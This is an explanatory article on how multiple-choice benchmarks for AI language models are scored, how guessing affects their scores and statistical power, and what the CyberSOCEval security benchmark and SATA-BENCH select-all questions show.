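# Multiple-choice tests of AI models: repeatability, realism, guessing, and what they show about security work

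## How multiple-choice tests are scored and why guessing matters

A multiple-choice test asks the test-taker to choose from a list of possible answers to each question. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the format to American schools, which adopted it more than a hundred years ago to save time on essay examinations. Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40% used multiple choice and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

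Some of these benchmarks concern computer security. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses multiple-choice questions to test models on the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A SOC manager who reads that one model scored 55% on such a test and another 47% wants to know whether the first would do better on the job. It helps to know first how the answers were turned into a percentage and how much of that percentage is luck.

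### One question in three forms

Suppose an analyst receives this (invented) record from an office computer:

- 09:14 Word opens the file invoice.docm.
- 09:14 Word starts PowerShell, a Windows tool for running scripts.
- 09:15 PowerShell saves a program, updater.exe, in a temporary folder.
- 09:15 PowerShell adds updater.exe to the registry's Run key.
- 09:16 updater.exe connects to an unfamiliar outside address.

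Windows keeps its settings in the registry, and it starts every program listed under the registry's Run key each time the user logs in. So the fourth event is the one that lets the malware survive a restart.

A single-answer question has exactly one correct option. Here it might read "Which event lets the malware survive a restart?", with these options:

- A. Word starts PowerShell.
- B. PowerShell saves updater.exe in a temporary folder.
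- C. PowerShell adds updater.exe to the Run key.
- D. updater.exe connects to an outside address.

C is correct. The three wrong options, usually called distractors, are decent ones because they describe real events, so a model cannot rule them out just by checking whether the events happened.

In a multiple-answer question any number of options may be correct, and the model has to find all of them. "What did the malware do? Select all that apply":

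- A. It used PowerShell.
- B. It encrypted the user's documents.
- C. It arranged to start again at the next login.
- D. It contacted an outside address.
- E. It switched off the antivirus software.

The correct set is A, C and D.

The third form gives no list of options, so the model writes a free-form answer. Asked "What lets the malware survive a restart?", one model might write that the program added itself to the Run key, and another that it created an autostart entry in the registry. Both are right, but a program that compares the text letter by letter with a stored answer would fail at least one of them. Instead, a person can judge whether the meaning agrees, or a second model can compare the answer with a reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call the second method answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They also point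 out that a free-form question requires the model to produce the answer, while multiple choice only requires it to tell a correct answer from some incorrect ones.

### Marking several correct options

Single-answer questions are simple to mark, with one point for the correct option and none for a wrong one. When a question has several correct options, the marker has to decide how many points to give a partly correct selection.

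Suppose the correct answers to the multiple-answer question above are A, C and D, and a model selects A, C and E. Under exact match, which gives credit only if the model selects every correct option and no wrong one, it scores 0. The Jaccard score gives partial credit by dividing the number of options that are both selected and correct (A and C, so two) by the number that are selected or correct (A, C, D and E, so four), which makes 0.5. If the model had selected only A and C, it would still score 0 under exact match, but its Jaccard score would be 2/3. A benchmark then averages the scores over all questions. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a collection of select-all-that-apply questions, does this with both rules.

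The scoring rule can affect a score on a multiple-answer test more than the choice of model does, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the rule. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a small security model's answers to one set of CyberSOCEval questions scored 19.39% by exact match and 51.85% by Jaccard. Scores on human exams vary in the same way. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied many published scoring rules to 1,931 existing answers from dental students, and the average mark per question ranged from 0.5 to 0.98 points depending on the rule.

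### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is how consistently a test gives the same result when the original team or another team runs it again. Multiple choice makes the marking repeatable, since the same selection always earns the same mark, but the score depends on the whole evaluation pipeline. That includes the prompt, the settings under which the model generates text, the step that reads the answer, the scoring rule and the averaging. The model may also answer differently on a second run. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero. This setting is meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words.

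Scoring programs can also misread a model's answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, so the program must find the chosen letter somewhere in the text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 answers from eight small models and compared their readings with those of common extraction programs. Simple pattern matching agreed with the human readers almost perfectly (97.9 on a scale where 100 is full agreement) when the prompt fixed the form of the answer. Agreement fell to 84.3 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

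Validity is how far a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues consider a benchmark valid to the degree that its scores support claims about that ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) separates content validity (whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure) from criterion validity (whether scores rise and fall with some outside measure of the ability). Realism, or how closely the test resembles the work, is one part of validity.

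A test can be perfectly repeatable and have no validity. For example, someone writing a hundred security questions might take more care over the correct options than the wrong ones, so that the correct option is always the longest. A three-line program that picks the longest option would then score 100% every time, without any knowledge of security. Repeating the test would not expose the fault, because the score would never change. An analyst would have to examine the options or try the program on real work.

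If a test's results swing widely from run to run, a single score is weak evidence of anything, however realistic the task. A test therefore needs some repeatability, which may be why test designers give up so much to get it. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) rightly argues that reliable benchmarks are not the final goal. According to the government network's guide, once evaluators decide to automate the marking, they also drift towards testing abilities that a machine can mark.

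### The arithmetic of guessing

The chance baseline is the score a test-taker can expect from guessing without reading the question. For single-answer questions with k options, picking at random gives a baseline of 1/k, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Other ways of guessing can give a different baseline. If C is the correct option in 40% of the questions, a model that always answers C scores 40%.

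Most models know some of the answers. The standard way of describing this splits the test in two. A model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and gets all of those right. On the remaining share, 1 − p, it picks at random and gets one in k right. Its expected score is therefore

score = p + (1 − p)/k

A model that knows 30% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random can expect to score 0.30 + 0.70/4 = 47.5%, with more than a third of its marks coming from lucky guesses.

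Running the formula backwards gives the correction for guessing. Subtract 1/k from both sides and the right-hand side becomes p(1 − 1/k). Divide by 1 − 1/k, and

p = (score − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

For the model above, (0.475 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.30, which is the share of answers it knew. Pure guessing gives a corrected score of zero, and doing worse than chance gives a negative one. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses this formula because its questions have different numbers of options, so raw percentages would not be comparable.

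Schoolteachers have long known the same correction as a penalty, in which a test-taker gains one point for each correct answer and loses 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong one, where k is the number of options. Kanzow and colleagues trace its first description to 1924, and *STEER-ME* (2025), a microeconomics benchmark, applies it to language models. On a four-option test, someone guessing at random gains one point on one question in four and loses a third of a point on each of the other three, for an average score of zero.

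These calculations assume that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, that the options give nothing away, and that the model spreads its guesses evenly. Partial knowledge violates the first assumption, and Kanzow and colleagues think that most human examinees have some. If the model that knows 30% of the answers can rule out two of the four options on every other question, it scores 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 65%, and the correction credits it with knowing 53%. Firm but mistaken beliefs have the opposite effect, because a model that confidently picks a wrong option does worse than it would by guessing at random.

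*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes measuring the first of these effects by pooling the options of several questions, so that five four-option questions, for example, share one list of twenty. A model that recognises an answer will still find it in the longer list, but one that had reached it by ruling out three weak distractors may now choose the answer to another question. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the elimination credit. No formula based on 1/k can remove this credit from an ordinary score.

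### What guessing costs in precision

Even where the assumption holds, the correction adjusts the average score but doesn't remove the noise from guessing. Guessing adds random variation to every score and narrows the gaps between models' scores, so it takes more questions to tell two models apart.

Guessing narrows the gap between a model that knows 30% of the answers and one that knows 40%. Without guessing, their scores would differ by 10 points. If both guess at random on the questions they don't know, their expected scores are 47.5% and 55% with four options, a gap of 7.5 points, and 37% and 46% with ten options, a gap of 9 points.

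How many questions would show that such a gap is more than chance? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. A score s on n questions has a standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the true one, of √(s(1 − s)/n). For the gap between two independent scores, square the two standard errors, add them and take the root. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, so it just excludes zero when the gap equals 1.96 standard errors. Solving that for n gives

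n = 1.96² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / gap²

With four options, the bracket is 0.475 × 0.525 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.497. Multiplying this by 1.96² (3.84) and dividing by 0.075² gives about 340 questions.

| | Four options | Ten options | No guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | 47.5% and 55% | 37% and 46% | 30% and 40% |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 9 points | 10 points |
| Value of the bracket | 0.497 | 0.482 | 0.450 |
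| Questions needed | about 340 | about 230 | about 170 |

Guessing among four options thus doubles the number of questions the test needs. Most of the increase comes from the smaller gap, because the formula squares it. Correcting the scores afterwards would not help, because it restores the gap to 10 points but increases the standard error by the same factor. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, found an equivalent result in simulated medical examinations, where penalties for wrong answers changed no pass or fail decisions once the pass mark was adjusted for them. In a real examination, a penalty may persuade students to leave questions blank, but a correction applied after the model has answered cannot have that effect.

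These are minimum figures. If the true gap is exactly as large as expected, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many questions. Models also tend to get questions about the same log or document right or wrong together, so a test is less informative than its length suggests. Accounting for this tripled Miller's standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

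Working in the other direction, both models usually answer the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. That removes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set. It cannot remove the luck of the guesses, because each model makes its own. In the most favourable case the stronger model knows everything the weaker one knows plus another 10%, and the bracket in the formula gives way to the variance of the question-by-question difference: 0.09 without guessing, 0.19 with ten options and 0.29 with four. The test then needs about 35, 90 and 200 questions. So the better method of comparison makes guessing relatively more expensive, almost six times as many questions with four options as with none. (The 35 is only indicative. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in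 LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that with fewer than a few hundred questions.)

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Yet a two-point gap between models is often small enough to be due to chance, even on a few thousand questions, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for such comparisons.

Showing the options lets a machine mark answers the same way every time, but it makes the test less realistic, because an analyst at work has no list with the answer on it. It also lets a model gain marks by guessing. Using more options, or questions with several correct ones, can remove most of the effect of guessing, but the model still chooses from a list.

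## A security benchmark that chose multiple choice: CyberSOCEval

Meta, which develops the Llama language models, and the security company CrowdStrike released CyberSOCEval in September 2025 and corrected some of its results that autumn. The benchmark has two parts. In the malware part, a model reads logs of what malicious programs did on a test computer and answers 609 questions about them. In the threat-intelligence part, it reads 45 published reports on attacks or groups of attackers and answers 588 questions about them.

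Deason and colleagues wanted to give model developers a target and security teams a way to choose between models. The security company Sophos had already tested models on SOC tasks, such as summarising an incident and rating its severity, but kept its tests private. Public question sets such as CyberMetric, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions on security standards, mostly test what a model remembers. In CyberSOCEval, the model has to work out what a given piece of evidence means.

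### From a malware sample to an exam question

CyberSOCEval's malware part uses malware that commonly hits businesses running Windows. Some samples were ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Others stole passwords and financial details or, like the Remcos family, gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The rest were built to get past security software by disabling it or tampering with the hooks it uses to watch running programs.

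The team ran each sample on an isolated Windows 7 system in CrowdStrike's Falcon Sandbox, which logs what a program does. The log lists the processes that ran, the files the malware left behind, its network traffic and any known signs of malicious behaviour. Logs often approach or exceed 128,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which models read text), the most that several of the models could take in.

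Llama 3.2 90B, one of Meta's models, drafted the questions. It was told to act as a SOC expert with more than 15 years' experience and write a hard interview question on a given topic, with around six options and possibly several correct ones. The correct options had to follow from the log. A validator model then checked each question and its answers. If it found a fault, the pipeline discarded the question and tried again, up to a fixed number of times. Finally, security experts reviewed every question by hand and edited where needed.

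The threat-intelligence reports came from CrowdStrike, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Llama 3.2 90B and the newer Llama 4 Maverick wrote most of the questions, using two methods. In the first, a model took a report and a category, such as a stage of an attack, and wrote a question about it. For these questions, the validator was instructed to reject any whose answer the report stated directly, so that answering would require reasoning. In the second, a model turned the report into chains of relationships (an attacker uses a piece of malware, which exploits a flaw, which affects an industry) and then wrote a question that required following a chain over several steps. Experts reviewed all of these questions too, and the team wrote a few more by hand whose answers depend on a chart or picture.

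### One question of each kind

Deason and colleagues illustrate the malware part with a shortened, made-up log in which a program called invoice_scanner.exe starts other Windows programs, connects to two outside addresses and drops a malicious file. The first question asks which Windows function call most strongly indicates process injection, in which malware runs its code inside another program. The options are CreateRemoteThread, RegSetValue, InternetOpenUrl and ReadFile.

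Almost every program reads files, so ReadFile indicates very little. RegSetValue changes a registry setting, and InternetOpenUrl opens a web address. CreateRemoteThread is the correct option because it starts a new thread inside a different process, which is what an injector needs to do.

Anyone who knows Windows well could answer this question without looking at the log. The real questions should be harder to answer that way, because the instructions required the correct options to come from the log and most of the questions have more than one correct option. The previous section's invented question about what the malware did is closer to the real format, since three of its five options are correct.

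The threat-intelligence example is a real question about a CrowdStrike report on a Mac version of the malware ChromeLoader. It asks how the attacker first gained access. The evidence is in a screenshot of a tweet containing malicious QR codes. A model has to notice the codes, connect them to the start of the attack and pick the matching option.

All six models tested on this question answered it correctly when they received the report as page images. When they received only the extracted text, only OpenAI's o3 did. When they received both, o3, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly, but the other three failed even though they had the images. Deason and colleagues suspect that models rely too heavily on text when they have it, though a single question can only illustrate this.

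### Why the team chose this format

The team set three criteria for the benchmark. High scores should translate into real gains in efficiency, the evaluation should be fully automatic, and there should be enough questions to detect moderate differences between models. Multiple choice makes automatic marking possible, and it helps with the number of questions because marking each additional one takes almost no extra work.

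Multiple choice makes the first criterion harder to meet. Deason and colleagues accept that it imperfectly represents work in which a system writes its own answers and decides when to act. They chose it to make the results repeatable and easy to interpret, "at the cost of some reduction in realism". To compensate, they used a relatively large number of options and several correct answers, which limits guessing but doesn't make the task any closer to an analyst's work.

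It is also unclear how many options the questions have, because the paper gives several figures:

| Where the figure appears | Malware | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the test | up to ten | up to six |
| Calculation of the chance baseline | nine | six |
| Instructions to the question-writing model | around six | four to six, or exactly five |
| Limit in the published code | eight | none |

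These figures may not all conflict, because the experts could add or remove options when they edited. The chance baseline calculation includes a malware question with nine correct options, so at least one question must have exceeded the code's limit of eight. But if the drafting model mostly followed its instructions, a typical malware question has about six options, and random guessing would do somewhat better than the 0.63% that Deason and colleagues calculate for nine options.

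Not every question has several correct answers. By the same calculations, 236 of the 608 malware questions and 201 of the 588 threat-intelligence questions have exactly one. The drafting instructions for the category-based threat-intelligence questions called for the words "Pick all that apply" whenever more than one option was correct. If the experts kept that wording, a model could take its absence as a hint to choose only one option.

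### The 2025 results

Deason and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, including o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They finished the work before Claude 4 and GPT-5 came out, so the scores describe models from the first half of 2025 and earlier. Counting only exact matches as correct, the models scored about 23–34% on the malware questions and 43–53% on the threat-intelligence questions. Larger and newer models tended to do better.

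The 43–53% range applies to reports supplied as page images. The models scored 5 to 10 points higher with extracted text, and adding the images to the text did not raise scores further and sometimes lowered them slightly. The image scores therefore partly measure how well a model reads a picture of a page. The text scores are more relevant to a security team that plans to give its model plain text.

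Cutting the malware logs down to the fields the team considered important did not change any model's score by a statistically significant amount, though most models scored a couple of points higher with the full log. Deason and colleagues infer that models use only part of the data. There may be a simpler explanation, since their published code also filters each log before passing it to the model that drafts the questions. If the questions came from a filtered log, the discarded fields would rarely contain an answer.

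CyberSOCEval has enough questions to separate the best models from the worst, but often not to separate neighbours in the ranking. By the formula in the previous section, two models' scores must differ by about 5 points on malware, or nearly 6 on threat intelligence, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The whole field spans only 11 points on one part and 10 on the other. Comparing the models question by question would make smaller differences detectable, but the threat-intelligence questions come in clusters of about 13 per report, which makes differences harder to detect.

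Neither part has a human score, so it is hard to say how bad 34% is. Experienced analysts might score 90% on the malware questions, or only 50%, because exact-match scoring is harsh and some of the questions require judgement. Deason and colleagues conclude that current models have a long way to go. The gap between the models' scores and 100% supports them, but nobody knows how much of that gap a good analyst could close.

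### Scores since then

Another team reran the threat-intelligence part in October 2025. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* reports scores of 54.25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 53.57% for GPT-4o, under identical prompts. The team's best model, CyberPal-2.0-14B, scored 45.07% with only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The team skipped the malware part because it had trained its models on texts of at most 8,000 tokens, and even the shortened logs are about 32,000 tokens long.

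Newer malware scores come from *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, October 2026), which kept 478 of the 609 questions for testing. Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model small enough for a single workstation, scored 20.3% by exact match. Two larger security models from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works, scored higher. The 30-billion-parameter alias3-mini scored 28.2%, and the 800-billion-parameter alias3-max scored 29.7%, or 30.3% when it had room for longer answers.

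A very small model of 2026 scores close to the weakest large ones of 2025, and a very large security specialist scores in the middle of the old range. The comparison is loose because Mayoral-Vilches used fewer questions, forced the answers into a fixed format and allowed little or no reasoning before answering. The test also included none of the leading general models of 2026, so the old maximum of 34% is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

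The newer results also bear on a finding that surprised Deason and colleagues. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had made large gains in mathematics and programming but showed no comparable advantage on CyberSOCEval. Deason and colleagues suggest that such models may need training on security data and worked examples of security reasoning.

That may be right, but o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than how long they reason, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Mayoral-Vilches tested one small security model with and without reasoning. It scored 20.7% when it answered immediately and 25.7% when it could first reason for a limited time. That 5-point gain is close to the smallest that 478 questions can reliably detect, and larger models may behave differently. Still, the result is some evidence that reasoning helps on these questions, though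 less than in mathematics.

### How much of the test was repeatable

The marking was repeatable, and the program reports a Jaccard score alongside exact match. Other parts of the evaluation were less fixed. Deason and colleagues left temperature and similar settings at each provider's defaults. Many customers use the models this way, but default settings usually leave some randomness in the choice of words, and a provider can change them. The team also rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question) for some models whose answers often came back in a form the program could not read. This was sensible, since a missing bracket shouldn't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. But it means the models did not all take quite the same test, and another team would need the same adjusted prompts to reproduce the scores.

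Some answers stayed unreadable, and Meta's *Malware Analysis*, the guide to running that part of the benchmark, lists a separate count for them. How a team treats these answers can change the score. In Mayoral-Vilches's first run of alias3-max, 449 of the 478 answers were valid and 142 were correct. Counting the invalid answers as wrong gives the published score of 29.7%, while leaving them out would give 31.6%.

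A bug in the benchmark's code had a larger effect. The first version of the paper reported malware scores of about 15–28%. Microsoft's security AI evaluation group then found the bug, and in October 2025 Deason and colleagues corrected it, which raised the range to 23–34%. They do not explain what the bug was. The bottom of the range rose by about 8 points and the top by about 6, which is more than the gap needed to tell two models apart.

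The original scores had confidence intervals, but those account only for chance and could not have revealed a fault in the program. The old numbers also persisted after the correction. The summary table in the revised paper still gives 15–28%, and SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a critical review of security benchmarks, describes the malware scores as ranging from the teens to the high twenties.

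### From the score to the job

All the malware ran on Windows, and the sample includes few novel or specialised threats. Deason and colleagues argue that the results should still say something about attacks that use no malicious file, because most events look the same in a log whether a program or a person caused them. For instance, a command typed into a terminal can leave the same trace as one issued by malware. This is plausible for single events, but the benchmark contains no logs from such attacks to test it. Theft of company secrets and improper access to sensitive systems may not show up in these logs.

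Llama models may also have had an advantage. Meta used only its own models to draft the questions, because other companies' terms of use restrict what customers may do with their models' output, and a model may find questions easier when a related model wrote them. Deason and colleagues hoped that expert editing would reduce the effect but could not rule it out. Any advantage was not enough to put Llama 4 Maverick, which had helped write the questions, clearly ahead of GPT-4o in the October 2025 rerun. Maverick answered four more of the 588 questions correctly, but GPT-4o had a slightly higher Jaccard score. Measuring any advantage would take a comparable set of questions from a neutral author.

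The most important caveat is that Deason and colleagues designed the benchmark to meet the first of the three criteria but did not test whether it does. They did not measure any gain in efficiency, or check whether the models that ranked higher also did better at real SOC work. They warn against reading a score as a forecast of how a model will perform in a particular organisation, whose data and attackers may look quite different. They make only the fair and modest claim that the scores give a relative signal of which of two systems reasons better about security, and they expect organisations to build tests on their own data as well.

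SentinelOne, which competes with CrowdStrike, approves of the benchmark's statistics but objects to its form. It points out in its review that somebody has already chosen the question and gathered the evidence before the model starts, and these are often the hardest parts of an analyst's job. The model never has to sort through several alerts, ask a follow-up question or look for another source of logs. A competitor has reasons to find fault, but Deason and colleagues concede much of this and left a test of incident response for future work.

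CrowdStrike has since become more critical of public benchmarks. Its *Benchmaxxing* (August 2026) is named after the practice of tuning a system to a benchmark in ways that harm the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. This can happen even if a developer never trains on the questions, because repeatedly checking a system against a public test and keeping the changes that raise the score gradually fits the system to that test. CrowdStrike adds that a high average can hide a group of cases in which the system fails badly, and that most security benchmarks do not test whether an AI system can follow an attack from start to finish and devise a new defence.

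The company still names CyberSOCEval as a useful public benchmark, but for decisions about deployment it recommends private tests built on an organisation's own data and workflows. It says that it changes its own test material regularly and keeps its test writers separate from its system builders. Private tests are appealing because anyone can download CyberSOCEval's questions, including companies collecting training data for their next model. But outsiders cannot inspect a private test. Microsoft's team found the error in the malware scores because Meta had published the code.

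## Several correct answers: what they do to guessing and to scores

Deason and colleagues limited guessing by using questions with several correct options. A guesser has to choose the exact set of correct options, and there are far more possible sets than options. But this strict marking also gives low scores to models and people who know most of the answer, so a score of 34% on a multiple-answer test means something quite different from 34% on a single-answer test.

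### How hard it is to guess a set

When a question can have several correct answers, a test-taker can select or leave out each option. With n options, this allows 2ⁿ − 1 possible answers, excluding a blank one: 31 with five options, 63 with six and 511 with nine. A random guess among these is right 3.2% of the time with five options and 0.2% with nine, compared with 20% and 11% on single-answer questions with the same numbers of options.

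The odds improve if the guesser happens to select the right number of options. The number of different sets of K options among n is

C(n, K) = n!/(K! × (n − K)!)

where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1. If K options are correct and the guesser selects K at random, the chance of an exact match is 1/C(n, K). The first section's question about what the malware did has five options, of which A, C and D are correct. There are C(5, 3) = 10 sets of three, so a guesser who selects three options has a 10% chance.

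The number of sets rises quickly as K approaches half of n. With nine options, there are 9 sets of one option, 36 of two, 84 of three and 126 of four. So within one test, questions with a single correct option are much easier to guess than those with three or four.

These odds apply to blind guessing, which is nearly worthless when a question has several correct options. Luck still plays a part whenever a model can judge only some of the options correctly. If it judges seven of nine correctly and guesses at random on each of the other two, it gets the whole set right one time in four.

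### CyberSOCEval's chance baseline

For the malware part, Deason and colleagues assume nine options per question and calculate what two kinds of guesser would score. One picks a number from one to nine at random, then selects that many options at random. On a question with one correct option, this guesser has a 1/9 chance of picking the right number and then a 1/9 chance of picking the right option, or 1/81 overall. With three correct options, the chance is 1/9 × 1/84, or 1/756. Across the benchmark's mix of questions, this guesser averages 0.63%.

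The other kind always selects exactly one option. This can succeed only on the 236 questions (out of 608) that have a single correct option, and there it works one time in nine:

236/608 × 1/9 = 4.3%

That is seven times the score of the first guesser, without any more knowledge of malware.

For the threat-intelligence part, Deason and colleagues assume six options and give a range of 1.74% to 2.9%. The lower figure again belongs to a guesser who picks a random number of options. The upper one belongs to a guesser who always selects two, because two is the most common number of correct options. But selecting two is not the best blind strategy. The paper's own counts show what a guesser would score by always selecting the same number:

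| Options selected | Questions with that many correct | Possible sets | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 6 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 256 | 15 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 113 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.7% |

Guessing exactly one option on every question scores 201/588 × 1/6 = 5.7%, almost twice the paper's upper figure. Questions with two correct options are more common, but a guesser has to choose among 15 pairs instead of six single options.

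The true baseline may be higher still. If the threat-intelligence questions have five options, as some of the drafting instructions specified, selecting one option scores 6.8%. If the malware questions typically have six options instead of nine, the same strategy scores 6.5% on them. If the words "Pick all that apply" appeared on every threat-intelligence question with several correct options and on no others, a guesser could select two options where the words appeared and one elsewhere, and score about 8.6%.

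A chance baseline should assume the best strategy available to someone who can't answer the questions. A model trained mostly on single-answer tests is more likely to select one option than a random number of them, though random selection is easy to analyse. The best strategy also depends on the test. On *SATA-BENCH*, always selecting one option scores zero because every question has at least two correct options.

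The correction hardly affects CyberSOCEval's main results, since 43–53% is far above both 2.9% and 5.7%, but it matters for weak models. A small model that scored 5% on the threat-intelligence part would seem to be well above chance by the paper's figures, when it might only tend to choose one letter.

### The price of exact match

Under exact-match scoring, a model gets no credit for a question whether it misjudges one option or six. Suppose a capable model judges each option correctly with probability q, and its errors on different options are independent. Its probability of getting all n options right is then qⁿ.

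| Options judged correctly | Score with four options | Six options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 26% | 13% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 39% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 63% |

With nine options per question, a model that judges 90% of options correctly fails most of the questions. Raising that accuracy to 95% adds 24 points to the score, so a small improvement in judgement can look like a large one.

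Running the formula backwards on CyberSOCEval's scores gives a rough estimate of how often the models judged individual options correctly. On the malware part, a score of 23–34% with nine options corresponds to judging about 85–89% of options correctly. On the threat-intelligence part, 43–53% with six options corresponds to 87–90%. Most of the gap between the two parts' scores could therefore come from the number of options. But if the malware questions typically have only six options, the malware estimate falls to 78–84%, and the models really were worse at malware.

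A rate of 85–89% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that selects nothing already gets about 74% of the options right. The malware questions have on average only 2.4 correct options out of nine. The 2025 models scored roughly halfway between 74% and 100%.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that errors on different options are independent. Some questions are hard throughout, and a model that misreads a log may get three related options wrong for the same reason. Errors then cluster in a few questions, so more of the other questions are fully correct. For example, a model that judges every option correctly on half the questions and 70% of the options correctly on the other half has an average of 85%. The formula gives it a score of 23%, but it would score 52%.

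In human examinations, errors cluster somewhat within questions. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, students marked each of five or six statements per question as true or false. They marked 86.1% of the statements correctly. If their errors had been independent, they would have got 47% of the five-statement questions and 41% of the six-statement ones fully right, but they got 51% fully right. *Knowledge Gaps in Evidence-Based Extravasation Management*, a survey of surgical specialists in Türkiye, asked for the four features of a severe grade of leakage from a drip into the surrounding tissue. At most 59% of the surgeons recognized any given feature. If they had recognized each feature independently, at most 12% would have found all four, but 13.9% did.

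If models' errors cluster in the same way, the 85–89% for malware is too high. The rates could be at most 91–93%, and only if every failed question contained a single wrong decision.

### How models go wrong on select-all questions

*SATA-BENCH*, which a team at Amazon built in 2025, separately measures whether a model selected too many answers, too few or the wrong ones. An exact-match score does not distinguish these errors. The benchmark's 1,604 questions cover reading comprehension, toxic language, news, biomedicine, law and descriptions of events. Most began as labelling tasks, such as finding all the topics that apply to a news article. The team drew the distractors at random from the labels in the same pool that did not apply. Three people checked every question, and the team dropped those the checkers could not agree on.

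OpenAI's o3 had the best exact-match score of the 27 models, 41.8%. GPT-4.1 had the best Jaccard score, 75.2%, and an exact-match score of 40.5%. Part of the gap between the two measures comes from the number of options, because an exact match requires judging every option correctly. The biomedical and legal questions have 15 options each, so a model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 46% of those questions fully right.

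The clearest fault was selecting too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected an average of 1.1 fewer options than it should have, and most other models also selected too few. The model that did best on this measure selected the right number on only 48% of the questions. The team suspects that models learn to do this from training and tests in which one answer is always enough.

An answer can be an exact match only if it has the right number of options. In the published figures, o3 selected the right number on 46.1% of the questions and got 41.8% fully right, so when it had the right number, it had the right set about nine times out of ten. The non-experts who took the test selected the right number on 34.1% of the questions and the right set on 17.9%, so when they had the right number, they had the right set only about half the time. Some of o3's rate must come from easy questions, where both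 the number and the options are obvious. Still, the figures suggest that o3 more often selected too many or too few options than misjudged which ones were the most plausible.

An experiment on three models also supports this. When the prompt stated how many options were correct, their average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. Stating only the average number of correct options across the whole benchmark lowered the score from 33% to 27%. When the team split each question into several with one correct option each, the models got all the parts right 46% of the time. Worked examples and instructions to consider the options one by one did not help.

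*SATA-BENCH* concludes that models often recognise individual correct answers but don't know how many there are. This is probably right, but stating the number also makes the question easier. Knowing that three of nine options are correct cuts the possible answers from 511 to 84. A model that is sure of two can also guess the third, when it might otherwise have stopped. Any test-taker with partial knowledge would therefore get some of the 21-point gain.

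People leave out options too. According to the Pew Research Center, survey respondents agree with fewer items on a select-all list than when they have to answer yes or no to each one. This may be because separate questions make people think harder, or because some people tend to say yes to whatever a question asserts.

*SATA-BENCH* also reports that models avoid certain letters even when those letters are correct, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 found correct answers labelled M about 6% less often than correct answers in general. M is the thirteenth letter, so it can appear only on questions with at least 13 options, and those questions may be harder. The team says it cannot rule out an effect of position. A later version of the paper, which covers 32 models, adds a third bias, a tendency to include wrong options when unsure. The earlier figures are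 consistent with this, because between 10% and 20% of the options the larger models selected were wrong.

### Reading several answers from a model's probabilities

Small models often fail to write their answers in a usable form. For these models, *SATA-BENCH* took the probability they gave each letter as the first word of the reply, and counted every letter above a threshold as selected.

It is difficult to set one threshold for questions with different numbers of correct options because the probabilities of all possible first words add up to one. If a model divides the probability evenly between two correct options, each gets at most 50%. If it divides it evenly among five, each gets at most 20%. A threshold of 25% would accept both options in the first case and none in the second. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), which tests whether any one threshold can work for a whole set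 of questions, notes that the company TypeSafe uses 25% in an example with two correct choices out of three.

The *SATA-BENCH* team's remedy, called Choice Funnel, selects the options one at a time:

1. Take the most probable option, after correcting for the model's general preference for certain letters.
2. Remove it from the list and ask again.
3. From the second round on, include "None of the above" among the options.
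4. Stop when the model chooses "None of the above", or when it gives one option such a high probability that this is probably the last correct one left.

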